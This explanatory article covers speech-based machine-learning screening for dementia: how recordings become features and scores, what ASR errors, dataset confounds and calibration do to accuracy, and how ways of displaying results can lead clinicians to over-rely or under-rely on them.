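# Speech-based machine-learning screening for dementia: how results are shown to clinicians, and what is known about trust and over-reliance

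## Dementia screening by speech, and what trust and reliance mean

Speech-based dementia screening uses software to estimate, from a recording of a person's speech, whether they are cognitively impaired. The person describes a picture, lists words, retells a story or answers questions. The software measures what they say and how they say it, and a statistical model turns the measurements into a score. A clinician can use the score to help decide whether the person needs a full assessment. Researchers have studied the accuracy of these models far more than how clinicians use the scores.

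### Dementia, mild cognitive impairment and missed cases

Dementia is a syndrome, a group of symptoms that occur together, and many different diseases can cause it. Memory, language, problem-solving and other abilities decline enough to interfere with daily life. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people were living with dementia in 2021, with nearly 10 million new cases a year. Alzheimer's disease may contribute to 60–70% of cases. Trouble finding words is one of the early signs, which is part of the reason for screening by speech.

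Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence largely intact. Someone with MCI may take longer over the household accounts than they used to, but they still get them done. MCI may or may not progress to dementia. *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* puts the rate of progression to Alzheimer's disease at 3–15% a year, a wide range that shows how mixed the group is. Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026) point out in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* that many people with an MCI diagnosis have no Alzheimer's changes in the brain, and that the subdivisions of MCI are thresholds researchers set on continuous test scores. A model trained to sort people into these subdivisions is therefore learning the researchers' thresholds.

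Many people with either condition have no diagnosis. According to NHS England's *Primary Care Dementia Data, June 2026* (2026), the number of patients aged 65 and over with a recorded dementia diagnosis on 30 June 2026 was 66.2% of the number estimated to have the condition. MCI goes undiagnosed far more often. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026), roughly 20% of Americans aged 65 and older have MCI, and one recent study estimated that only 8% of older Americans with MCI receive a diagnosis.

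Dementia diagnoses are missed or late partly because early symptoms are mild and look like ordinary ageing, and partly because of how clinics work. A cognitive assessment takes time and training to administer and interpret, and in a survey by the Alzheimer's Association, 39% of primary care physicians said they were never, or only sometimes, comfortable diagnosing dementia. About 55% reported a shortage of specialists in their area, as did 71% of those in rural areas. *Building a cognitive screening and assessment pathway for primary care* (O'Brien, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the result at Penn Medicine, an American health system where long waits for the memory centre delay diagnosis and care. Missed and late diagnoses are also more common among Black and Hispanic older adults than among White older adults.

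An earlier diagnosis gives a family more time to plan, and the assessment may reveal a treatable condition. Depression, sleep apnoea, thyroid problems, vitamin deficiencies and the side effects of medicines can all produce symptoms like those of dementia. Earlier diagnosis can also allow treatment with lecanemab or donanemab, which remove the protein beta-amyloid from the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved these drugs only for people with MCI or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's whose tests confirm raised amyloid. They slow decline but do not stop it, and a patient may notice no benefit in the short term.

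The United States Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, has found insufficient evidence to weigh the benefits of screening older people for cognitive impairment against the harms. *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment* acknowledges this finding but still argues for early detection. A cheap speech test makes screening easier to carry out, but it doesn't establish that doctors should screen older people routinely, because the harms come largely from what happens after a result.

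### How a screen differs from a diagnosis

A screening test is a quick test used to decide who should have a full assessment, and it does not establish a diagnosis. To diagnose dementia, a physician combines cognitive testing, medical history, the course of the symptoms, other illnesses and often brain scans or blood and spinal-fluid markers, sometimes over several visits. Menezes and colleagues contrast this with the usual task for an AI model, which is to assign a person to one of a few fixed categories using data from a single point in time.

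The distinction also applies to paper tests. *Discriminative performance of the clock drawing test for screening cognitive function*, a study of primary care patients with high blood pressure, warns against treating the share who screened positive as the share who were ill. Two standard tests, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), produced different rates of positive results, partly because they differ in sensitivity to milder impairment. A positive screen means that a score fell on one side of a cut-off, and it does not identify the cause.

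Who reads a speech-based result depends on where the recording takes place. *Design of an artificial intelligence model to screen spontaneous speech* proposes using the score in primary care, to help a physician decide whom to refer, and at memory clinics, to help staff sort the people already referred. The primary care physician would probably be the more common first reader, since The King's Fund notes that most people in England first contact their general practitioner about dementia. That physician may have known the patient for years but has little time. A memory clinic has specialists and can offer a full assessment, so a misleadingly low score there would harm patients by moving them down the queue.

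Nurses may also read the screening results. *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia* is a protocol for home health care in which researchers record conversations between patients and visiting nurses and combine the recordings with the nurses' notes.

In a remote assessment, the person running the test may never meet the person taking it, and sometimes no clinician reads the result before the test-taker does. Vasallo, Linz and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot study to assess the effect of integrating an automated speech-based cognitive assessment*, put a speech test on BrainGuide, a public website about brain health. Over ten weeks, 416 visitors began the test and 154 finished it. Those who finished received a report with a score and a risk level, and 42% of them were rated high-risk. That figure is a poor guide to risk in the general public,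 because people who visit such a site are often already worried about their memory. Several of the authors work for the test's maker, ki:elements, and another works for Eisai, which sells lecanemab.

### The recorded tasks

Four kinds of task supply most of the speech. The example lines below are invented.

| Task | What the person does | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Picture description | Describes everything happening in a drawing. The usual one is the Cookie Theft picture, a kitchen scene in which a boy on a tipping stool reaches for a cookie jar while a sink overflows. | "He's up on the, the thing there, and he's getting those, and the water's going all over." |
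| Verbal fluency | Names as many items of one kind as possible in a fixed time, often animals in one minute. | "Dog, cat, horse, um, cow … sheep … did I say dog?" |
| Story recall | Listens to a short story and retells it, at once or after a delay. | "A man left his bag on the train, and somebody, I think a girl, brought it back." |
| Interview questions | Answers open questions about daily life, the past or memory itself. | "Yesterday I went to my daughter's. No, she came to me, and we had the usual." |

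Picture description is the most common task in this research. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline detection* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen studies, and nine of them used it, seven with the Cookie Theft picture. The task takes about a minute, and because every speaker looks at the same scene, a program can check which parts of it they mention. In the invented reply above, the speaker has seen the boy, the stool and the water, but uses "thing" and "those" in place of two nouns. One such sentence is not a sign of dementia on its own, since many healthy people talk like that when they are tired.

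Fluency and recall tasks have answers that an examiner can count, so software can compute the conventional test score. It can also measure the pauses, repetitions and word choices that the score leaves out. *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment* (2026) does both for the Syndrom-Kurz-Test, a German dementia test, using recordings from routine clinical practice. Interview answers are closer to ordinary talk, but what people say varies much more. Some projects drop the set task and record the medical visit itself.

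### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of impaired people whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of unimpaired people whom it does not flag. Suppose 100 people with cognitive impairment and 100 without take a speech test. If the software flags 80 of the first group, its sensitivity is 80% and it misses 20 people. If it leaves 70 of the second group unflagged, its specificity is 70%, and 30 people will go on to further tests for an impairment they do not have. The probability that a flagged person is impaired depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common impairment is among the people tested.

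Most models produce a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which the software flags a person. A lower cut-off catches more impaired people but raises more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a cut-off, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen impaired person above a randomly chosen unimpaired one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

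*SpeechDETECT*, a model that analyses the sound of the voice, had middling AUCs on two collections of recordings. On DementiaBank, which many research groups use as a benchmark, its AUC was 0.80, meaning that given one impaired and one unimpaired speaker, it would score the impaired one higher four times in five. On the second collection, which has recordings of 30 seconds or less from four speech tasks, the AUC was 0.70. If a clinic followed up the 40% of speakers with the highest scores in that second collection, it would find about 63% of the impaired ones, compared with about 40% if it picked the same number of speakers at random. The developers regard this as clinically useful, but more than a third of the impaired speakers would get no follow-up.

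All three measures describe the model working alone. Once a clinician reads the score, the accuracy of the clinician's decision is what matters to the patient, and it may be higher or lower than the model's.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the clinician does with the output, such as referring the patient, repeating the test or sending the patient home, and researchers measure it from those decisions. The two often go together, but not always. For example, a doctor may distrust the software but follow its score when she is short of time, or trust it but still examine every patient herself.

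Most of what clinicians and patients have told researchers about speech-based screening concerns trust. *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026) reports interviews with patients, carers and clinicians about software that runs a cognitive test as a conversation. Patients and carers trusted the results to different degrees, and one participant remarked that "Digital things do not lie to anybody." Clinicians treated a result only as a suggestion about whether someone should see a doctor. That is a sensible attitude towards a screening test, but it doesn't show how the same clinicians would respond to a low score for a patient who worried them. The BrainGuide pilot came a little closer to measuring behaviour. Of the 50 users who answered a question about seeing a doctor, 31 said they would, though they may not have gone.

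Over-reliance means following the software's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the output when it is right. Both depend on whether the output was correct, so frequent agreement with the software is not by itself evidence of over-reliance.

Ruth is an invented patient, a retired bookkeeper of 74 with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) who has started paying some bills twice. For her physician's new speech test, she describes the Cookie Theft picture fluently, because her difficulty is with memory and the picture stays in front of her. The software returns a low-risk score. Her physician had meant to book a longer cognitive test, but he over-relies on the score, tells her that her memory is normal for her age and doesn't book the test. Ruth stops mentioning the bills. By the time her daughter brings her back two years later, she can no longer manage her money and the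 best time to plan has passed.

In a second version of this case, the software correctly returns a high score, but the physician dismisses it because Ruth has just chatted with him so easily about her garden. This is under-reliance, and Ruth loses the same two years. A warning to distrust the software would have helped her in the first case but hurt her in this one.

Clinicians can also over-rely on a false alarm. Suppose Ruth has no cognitive impairment but speaks slowly because of depression, and receives a high score. If her physician takes the score as close to a diagnosis, she may spend months frightened, waiting for a memory clinic appointment, while her depression goes untreated.

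When he decides, the physician cannot know which of these situations he is in. Researchers can find out only by using cases where a full assessment has already established the diagnosis. They also need to know what the physician would have decided without the software. If he was going to reassure Ruth anyway, he made a mistake, but the low score did not cause it.

### The field in late 2026

Researchers have built many models to detect dementia from speech. *Automated MoCA scoring for Arabic speakers using hybrid AI* cites one review of 51 studies of language analysis for cognitive decline, with 17,340 participants in total, and another of 72 deep-learning studies of dementia and speech. Tests on new populations are less common. Menezes and colleagues reviewed 278 studies of AI for Alzheimer's disease, covering brain scans and other data as well as speech, and found that about 4% evaluated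 a model on a truly independent group of patients. Tests with clinicians are few and small. For *MemoCare* (2026), a screening app that uses voice and touchscreen, four clinicians, all of them co-authors, completed the whole assessment with mock responses and rated it. Their median rating was 4 out of 5 overall but 3 for the transparency of the results on individual test items. The team has not yet measured the app's diagnostic accuracy in patients.

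## How a recorded answer becomes features and a prediction

A speech-based screening program cleans the recording, finds the stretches of speech, and transcribes them. It then computes features from the sound and the transcript, which are numbers such as the share of time spent in pauses. A classifier uses these features to produce the score. Some newer models skip the transcript and work directly on the sound. In either design, a mistake at an early stage can change the score without any sign of it appearing on the clinician's screen.

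### Recording, cleaning and transcription

The recording usually contains sounds besides the patient's voice, such as a fan or the examiner's instructions and prompts. Software can estimate the steady background noise and subtract it. It can also even out the volume, so that a patient who sat far from the microphone does not seem to speak quietly. Of the thirteen studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, eight reduced noise and seven evened out the volume.

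Voice activity detection then separates speech from silence. The simplest form treats sound as speech whenever its energy exceeds a threshold. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, used this method to prepare ADReSS, the dataset that much of the field uses to test its models. They cut each person's picture description into segments of at most ten seconds, about 25 per person. The threshold affects every later measurement of pauses. If it is too high, the quiet end of a sentence counts as silence. The program also has to distinguish the patient's speech from the examiner's, or the examiner's words will affect the patient's features.

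Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the speech into text, and many systems also record when each word starts and ends. The usual measure of ASR mistakes is the word error rate, the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words the person spoke. Only three of Shankar's thirteen studies reported it, with rates from 31% to 34%. One difficulty is that ASR developers usually want clean, readable text, so their systems may leave out an "um" or a repeated word, which are part of the evidence in a cognitive test.

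### Four features and one transcription error

Four simple features illustrate the next stage:

- Speech rate = words spoken ÷ total time
- Pause share = time spent in pauses ÷ total time
- Type-token ratio = different words ÷ all words
- Pronoun-to-noun ratio = pronouns ÷ nouns

People with dementia tend to speak more slowly, pause more, and use a narrower vocabulary and more pronouns in place of nouns. Programs measure these features differently. Some exclude pauses from speaking time when they calculate speech rate, and each needs a minimum length for a gap to count as a pause.

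Suppose a patient describes the Cookie Theft picture in 12 seconds. The answer is invented, and the pauses are in brackets:

> The boy is on the (1.2 s) stool getting cookies. (1.4 s) She (1.0 s) is washing dishes and it is going all over the floor.

The patient says 20 words, 16 of them different, and pauses for a total of 3.6 seconds. The answer contains five nouns (boy, stool, cookies, dishes, floor) and two pronouns (she, it). Suppose the ASR misses "She", which the patient said quietly in 0.3 seconds between two pauses.

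| Feature | Calculation | Correct transcript | "She" missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech rate | 20 words ÷ 0.2 minutes | 100 words a minute | 95 words a minute |
| Pause share | 3.6 s ÷ 12 s | 30% | 32.5% |
| Type-token ratio | 16 ÷ 20 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Pronoun-to-noun ratio | 2 ÷ 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The pause share changes only if the program measures pauses as gaps between transcribed words, as Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) do in *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*. The lost word and the pauses on either side of it then become a single 2.7-second gap. A program that measured silence from the audio would still give a pause share of 30%.

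The pronoun-to-noun ratio changes most because it depends on only seven words. It halves, which makes the patient look healthier, while the slower speech and longer pause make the patient look more impaired. The second sentence also loses its subject, so a measure of grammar would count an error the patient didn't make. Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, added artificial errors to transcripts and found that deleted words harmed detection most, through their effect on measures of sentence structure and discourse.

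One missing word in 20 is a word error rate of 5%. At the rates that Shankar and colleagues found, this answer would contain six or seven errors. A real description is usually longer than two sentences, so each error counts for less. But the type-token ratio falls as people talk longer, because they reuse words like "the". Many programs therefore use a moving average, computing the ratio over a fixed-length window that slides through the transcript.

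### Acoustic sets, embeddings and the classifier

Researchers often take their acoustic features from a ready-made set. One of the most common, eGeMAPS, has 88 features that describe the pitch and loudness of the voice, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another, small irregularities between successive vibrations of the vocal folds, and how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. For most of these, the set includes an average and a measure of how much the value varies. ComParE, a larger set, has 6,373 features of broadly the same kinds.

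A learned embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a piece of speech or text. The network first learns general patterns from a large collection of recordings or documents, most of them unrelated to dementia. BERT does this for text and wav2vec 2.0 for speech. One version of wav2vec 2.0 turns a recording into 1,024 numbers. Similar recordings produce similar lists, but no single number corresponds to a pause, a word or any other feature a person could name.

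Researchers train the classifier on recordings of people whose diagnoses they already know. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. For their acoustic models, Luz and colleagues classified each segment of speech separately, then gave the person the label most segments had received.

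Using more features does not necessarily improve accuracy. Luz and colleagues also tried a set of 13, covering the lengths of pauses and stretches of speech, the speech rate and the number of stretches. Averaged over five classifiers, its accuracy on the test set was 0.60, the same as eGeMAPS, compared with 0.55 for ComParE. Features from manual transcripts reached 0.72. The training set had only 108 people, and among thousands of features some will separate those people by chance. In *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021), a decision tree using acoustic features showed this effect, with 79% accuracy in cross-validation on the training data and 61% on new people.

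### Which features a clinician can check

Features differ in whether a clinician could confirm them from the recording.

| Can a clinician check it? | Features | How |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, by listening | Pauses, repeated words | Play the passage back |
| Yes, with training | Syntactic complexity, unclear use of pronouns | Analyse an accurate transcript, as a speech-language pathologist would |
| No | Embeddings, spectral coefficients | Nothing in the recording corresponds to a single value |

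Spectral coefficients are numbers that summarise the shape of the sound's frequency spectrum over a fraction of a second. Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026) compare them with medical images in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*. A doctor can look at the part of an X-ray that influenced a model and see a tumour, but a highlighted patch on a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies over time, is much harder to connect with something a person can hear.

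When developers choose the features, they also determine much of what clinicians can later verify. If a high score is due largely to long pauses, the display can mark the pauses on a timeline, and the physician can play one back and discover that the patient stopped talking because a phone rang. If the score depends on the 300th number in an embedding, a method such as SHAP can still show that this number raised the score, but the physician has nothing to play back. Improving the display would not tell the physician what the number means.

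Listening to a recording can confirm that the speaker paused, but not why. Even so, *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia*, a study of 211 English and Spanish speakers, uses only speech timing and word choice, because many earlier studies used features with no clear clinical meaning.

### How much accuracy is lost to ASR

Early results suggested that a model could tolerate many transcription errors. In 2021 Luz and colleagues released ADReSSo, a successor to ADReSS that supplied recordings without transcripts. They transcribed the recordings with Google's speech recognition. The word error rates were fairly high, but a classifier using only the words was 77% accurate, comparable with earlier results from manual transcripts. Adding the acoustic features raised accuracy to 79%, which meant that one more person in the test set was classified correctly.

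Heitz, Schneider and Langer (2024), in *The Influence of Automatic Speech Recognition on Linguistic Features*, made the comparison directly on ADReSS. They tested a BERT model, which reads the transcript as embeddings, and a random forest that used named linguistic features. Shankar and colleagues give the AUCs:

| Model | Manual transcripts | ASR transcripts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.899 | 0.837 | 0.062 |
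| Random forest | 0.888 | 0.865 | 0.023 |

Given 100 pairs of one impaired and one unimpaired speaker, BERT would rank about 10 pairs in the wrong order with manual transcripts and about 16 with ASR transcripts. The random forest would go from about 11 to about 14. BERT was slightly more accurate than the random forest on manual transcripts but slightly less accurate on ASR transcripts, the only kind a fully automatic test will have. The dataset is too small to establish which model is better, but the result gives little reason to accept features that can't be checked in exchange for accuracy.

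Average word length and the moving-average type-token ratio were the most stable features, and the Flesch-Kincaid score was the least stable. Flesch-Kincaid uses the length of words and sentences to estimate how hard a text is to read. Speech has no full stops, so the transcriber has to decide where each sentence ends, which probably explains much of the instability. This gives clinics reason to be wary of any displayed feature that depends on sentence length.

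Newer work also finds that the choice of ASR system affects results. *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (Samanta, 2026) compared two sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on ADReSSo. The larger one consistently gave better results, and transcript quality made more difference than the complexity of the classifier. *LSEAD* (2026), a screening system built around a language model, reached its best accuracy, 90.0%, with Whisper transcripts and was less accurate with transcripts from wav2vec 2.0.

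These figures all describe accuracy over a group. A model can stay nearly as accurate even when individual transcripts contain serious mistakes, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. But a physician reading one patient's transcript may still see a serious mistake, such as a sentence missing its subject.

### Language models that score clinical constructs

Some signs that a specialist listens for are hard to count, such as leaving out the most important event in the picture or saying "she" without making clear who that is. Researchers have begun to use large language models to score these signs. In a later paper, Heitz and colleagues had a GPT model rate features such as word-finding difficulty, and checked the word-finding ratings against those of human raters. Adding these features to a random forest improved detection with both manual and ASR transcripts.

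Xu and colleagues built a fuller version for the Cookie Theft picture. They gave four language models a transcript, definitions of seven constructs and five worked examples, and asked for a score on each construct from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe):

- salience: whether the speaker mentions the most relevant things in the picture
- semantic categories: how specific the words are, such as "boy" or "child"
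- referential cohesion: whether it is clear what each pronoun refers to
- causal and temporal relations: whether events come in a logical order
- mental state language: what the speaker infers about the characters' thoughts and feelings
- structural language: grammar and speech
- general cognition: how well the speaker organises the description as a whole

These scores are easier to discuss than an embedding because a clinician can look for the unclear "she" in the transcript. In the invented answer above, neither "she" nor "it" refers to anything already mentioned. If the transcript omitted "She", the language model could find only one of these two unclear pronouns.

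Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier on the seven scores and tested it on ADReSS. With scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy was 0.85 on manual transcripts and 0.84 on ASR transcripts. With GPT-4o, it was 0.81 and 0.78. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.63 to 0.51, which is about chance. LLaMA-3.2-3B is small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers, without sending patient data elsewhere. All the models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

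Claude's totals were nearly equal, but the individual scores changed. On the larger collection that ADReSS comes from, the gap in salience between impaired and unimpaired speakers shrank from 1.15 standard deviations to 0.83 when ASR replaced manual transcripts. Four of the seven gaps shrank, one stayed the same and two grew. Among people with the same diagnosis at two visits, agreement between visits ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 with manual transcripts and from 0.36 to 0.45 with ASR, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement this low is weak support for showing an individual patient a change from "mild" to "moderate".

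Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to the old, poor-quality recordings. On clearer recordings from Wisconsin, LLaMA's scores separated the groups slightly better with ASR transcripts than with manual ones. Good audio explains why ASR would do little harm, but it is less clear why ASR would help. Only one of the seven constructs separated the Wisconsin groups reliably, so the improvement may be noise.

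Claude also made scoring mistakes that were unrelated to ASR. Eight speech-language pathologists reviewed its scores and explanations for ten people. Their average agreement was fairly high, at 3.99 out of 5, though they could see each person's diagnosis as they rated. They noticed that Claude scored informal forms such as "outta" and "hafta" as signs of impairment, and that it sometimes missed severe problems in the order of events. Claude also scored mental state language too severely. The examiner asks people to say what they see, and many healthy people do so without guessing what the mother is thinking. Claude gave unimpaired speakers an average of 1.48 on this construct, about halfway between mild and moderate impairment.

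### The ADReSS and Pitt recordings

Most of the results above come from one dataset, ADReSS. *Beyond surface form* (2025) traces it to the Pitt Corpus, which a University of Pittsburgh research programme recorded between 1983 and 1988. ADReSS has 156 people from that corpus, 78 with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without, matched for age and gender. All of them describe the Cookie Theft picture in English. Six of the thirteen studies in Shankar's review used ADReSS, so any similarity in their results may partly reflect the shared sample. Ten of the thirteen used English speakers only.

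The standard ADReSS test set has 48 people, so one person changes the accuracy by about two percentage points, and Claude's 0.85 and 0.84 are too close to tell apart. A score of 41 correct answers out of 48 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 93%. Thirty-four teams entered the original challenge, and many more have used the data since. With so many attempts on the same 48 people, some models will score well by luck, and those are the ones most likely to attract attention.

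The people in ADReSS are also easier to tell apart than the patients a physician would screen. In the training set, those with Alzheimer's disease averaged 17.0 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, and those without it averaged 29.1. Nobody in ADReSS has a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. Using a single picture narrows the test further, because a classifier that learns from missing mentions of the stool or the sink cannot use those omissions when the picture changes.

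A more serious fault of the original Pitt recordings is that background noise apparently differed between patients and controls, and models seem to have learned to tell the groups apart by the noise. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) cut out all the speech and trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on the remaining silences. It identified people with Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy. Another model, trained only on patients' and controls' voices, labelled people with 83.1% accuracy from the interviewer's voice. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

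Noise reduction and volume normalisation removed most of the problem, cutting accuracy to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on the full recordings. The ADReSS team had applied both steps, and a model that Liu and colleagues trained on the ADReSS silences was 56.7% accurate. High scores on unprocessed Pitt audio are therefore much more suspect than similar scores on ADReSS. The problem also occurs outside dementia research. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) tested five collections covering depression, Parkinson's disease and other conditions, and found that models often did as well on silence alone as on the full recordings.

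Nobody could have discovered this from the faulty model's score, because the 1,024 numbers it uses have no names. If the model had used pause share, a clinician might have noticed that the pauses on the recording did not match the result.

The same method can perform very differently on different datasets. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, trained a model that works directly on sound. Its accuracy was 0.893 on English data from ADReSS and ADReSSo, and 0.553 on new recordings of Chinese speakers describing an adapted Cookie Theft picture. The Chinese task was harder because the model had to sort people into three groups, including mild cognitive impairment, instead of two. It was also closer to the decision a physician faces.

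## Showing the result as a probability, a percentile or a risk band

A classifier outputs a number such as 0.62, and the developer has to decide what the clinician sees. The screen could show a percentage, a rank among other patients, a colour, or only a recommendation to refer. Each can mislead the clinician in a different way, even when the model works as intended.

### From the raw output to a flag

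Logistic regression uses this formula to convert z, the total of the weighted features, into a score:

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function converts a model's total of 0 to a score of 0.5, a total of 2 to 0.88 and a total of −2 to 0.12. A random forest can get its score from the share of its trees that classify the speaker as impaired, so 31 of 50 trees give 0.62. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so they look like probabilities. To find out whether they can be read as probabilities, the developer has to compare them with the diagnoses of people whose data were not used to develop the model.

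A threshold turns the score into a flag. Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2026), in *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening*, wanted to detect at least 90% of people with Alzheimer's disease in assisted-living homes. On transcripts from the Pitt Corpus, a threshold of 0.37 gave a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 65%. Lowering it to 0.25 cut specificity to 55%. They picked the threshold on the same test data they used to report these figures, so it will probably perform somewhat worse on new people.

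The choice of threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If the score is a true probability, the threshold that does the least harm is:

Threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)

Someone who thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm should flag everyone with a predicted probability above 20%. A threshold of 0.37 implies that a missed case is only about 1.7 times as bad. Mekulu and colleagues, who work in departments of industrial engineering, chose the 0.37 threshold themselves. They argue that a follow-up assessment can resolve a false alarm, whereas a missed case delays treatment. That argument is weaker where patients wait months for a memory clinic, so a clinic has good reason to set its own threshold.

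### Score calibration

A model's scores are well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% probability of impairment are impaired. When Mekulu and colleagues write that they "calibrated" their threshold, they mean that they chose a cut-off to reach a target sensitivity. This doesn't establish that 37% of people with a score of 0.37 are impaired.

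AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities shown would be half as large.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts people into groups with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the share who are impaired in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

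ECE = Σ (people in the group ÷ all people) × |share impaired − average score|

The symbol Σ means a sum over all the groups, and the vertical bars mean that the gap counts as positive in either direction. Here is an invented example with 100 people:

| People in the group | Average score | Share impaired | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 0.05 |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 |
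| 20 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.04 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.09, so the stated probabilities are off by nine percentage points on average. The model is overconfident at both ends of the probability scale, where a physician is most likely to act on the result, and the average does not show this. Some researchers use a variant of ECE that compares the model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label was correct.

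In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of three BERT-based dementia classifiers on the ADReSS test set, which has 24 impaired and 24 unimpaired people. All three were between 81% and 83% accurate and had an ECE of about 0.17. A physician would want to know about an error of 17 points, but 48 people are too few to measure it well. If five people each have a true probability of 50%, the share who are impaired can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Even a perfect model would therefore show a gap between its predicted 50% and the observed share, averaging about 19 points. Some of the 0.17 may be noise of this kind.

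A low expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough to make a model's scores useful. A model that gave everyone in the ADReSS dataset a score of 50% would have an ECE of zero, because half of them are impaired, but it could not tell impaired people from unimpaired people. In a clinic where 10% of patients are impaired, the same scores would be 40 percentage points too high.

### The same test in two populations

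Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The table compares the results in a clinic where 10% of the people tested are impaired with those in a research sample where 50% are.

| | 10% impaired | 50% impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired and flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Impaired but missed | 20 | 100 |
| Unimpaired but flagged (false alarms) | 180 | 100 |
| Unimpaired and not flagged | 720 | 400 |
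| Share of flagged people who are impaired | 31% | 80% |
| Share of unflagged people who are unimpaired | 97% | 80% |

The last two rows are the positive and negative predictive values. Of the 260 people flagged in the clinic, only 80 are impaired, because even a small error rate among 900 unimpaired people produces many false alarms. If 20% were impaired, roughly the share of older Americans with MCI, a flag would be correct half the time.

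The negative predictive value of 97% sounds more reassuring than it is, because 90% of the people tested were unimpaired. The software missed one impaired person in five.

Mekulu and colleagues' threshold would produce even more false alarms. With 90% sensitivity and 65% specificity, the software would flag 90 of the 100 impaired people and 315 of the 900 unimpaired ones, so 22% of its flags would be correct.

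Probabilities change in the same way. A model trained on a sample in which half the people are impaired produces probabilities that reflect that rate. Suppose its scores are perfectly calibrated in that sample, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the person is impaired. In the clinic there are nine unimpaired people for every impaired one, so the odds fall to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. For a score of 50%, the probability falls to 10%.

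Researchers recruit similar numbers of impaired and unimpaired people because a small study with few impaired people would give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping*, a 2026 review, describes a speech test for possible use in primary care. Hilsabeck and colleagues studied the test in 53 unimpaired and 51 impaired older adults. If a clinic displayed probabilities based on such a sample without adjustment, most would be too high.

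A developer who knows how common impairment is at a clinic can correct the odds with simple arithmetic. The correction assumes that impaired patients there speak like the impaired people in the research sample. This is doubtful for ADReSS, because its impaired speakers were more severely affected than many of the patients a physician screens. To be safe, the developer would have to recalibrate the scores using full assessments of the clinic's own patients. A few dozen patients would be too few, for the same reason that they are too few to measure the ECE.

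### Four ways to show one result

Suppose this test flags Ruth, the retired bookkeeper who has been paying some bills twice, at the clinic where 10% of patients are impaired. Her physician could see the result in any of these forms:

| Format | What the screen shows | What the physician could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "31% probability of cognitive impairment" | Ruth is probably fine, so she needs no follow-up. Her probability is in fact three times the clinic's average. |
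| Natural frequency | "Of every 100 patients flagged at this clinic, 31 have cognitive impairment and 69 do not" | The figure already takes account of the bills. It describes flagged patients in general. |
| Percentile | "Score at or above the 74th percentile of patients at this clinic" | Ruth has a 74% probability of impairment. |
| Colour band | "Red: high risk" | Ruth probably has dementia. Most flagged patients have no impairment. |

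A natural frequency is a count of people out of a stated group, such as "of 100 people flagged, 31 have dementia and 69 do not." Its main advantage is that it displays the 69 false alarms, which a physician who sees only "31%" has to infer. Stating the group also makes it easier to notice when the figure comes from a different kind of clinic than the physician's own.

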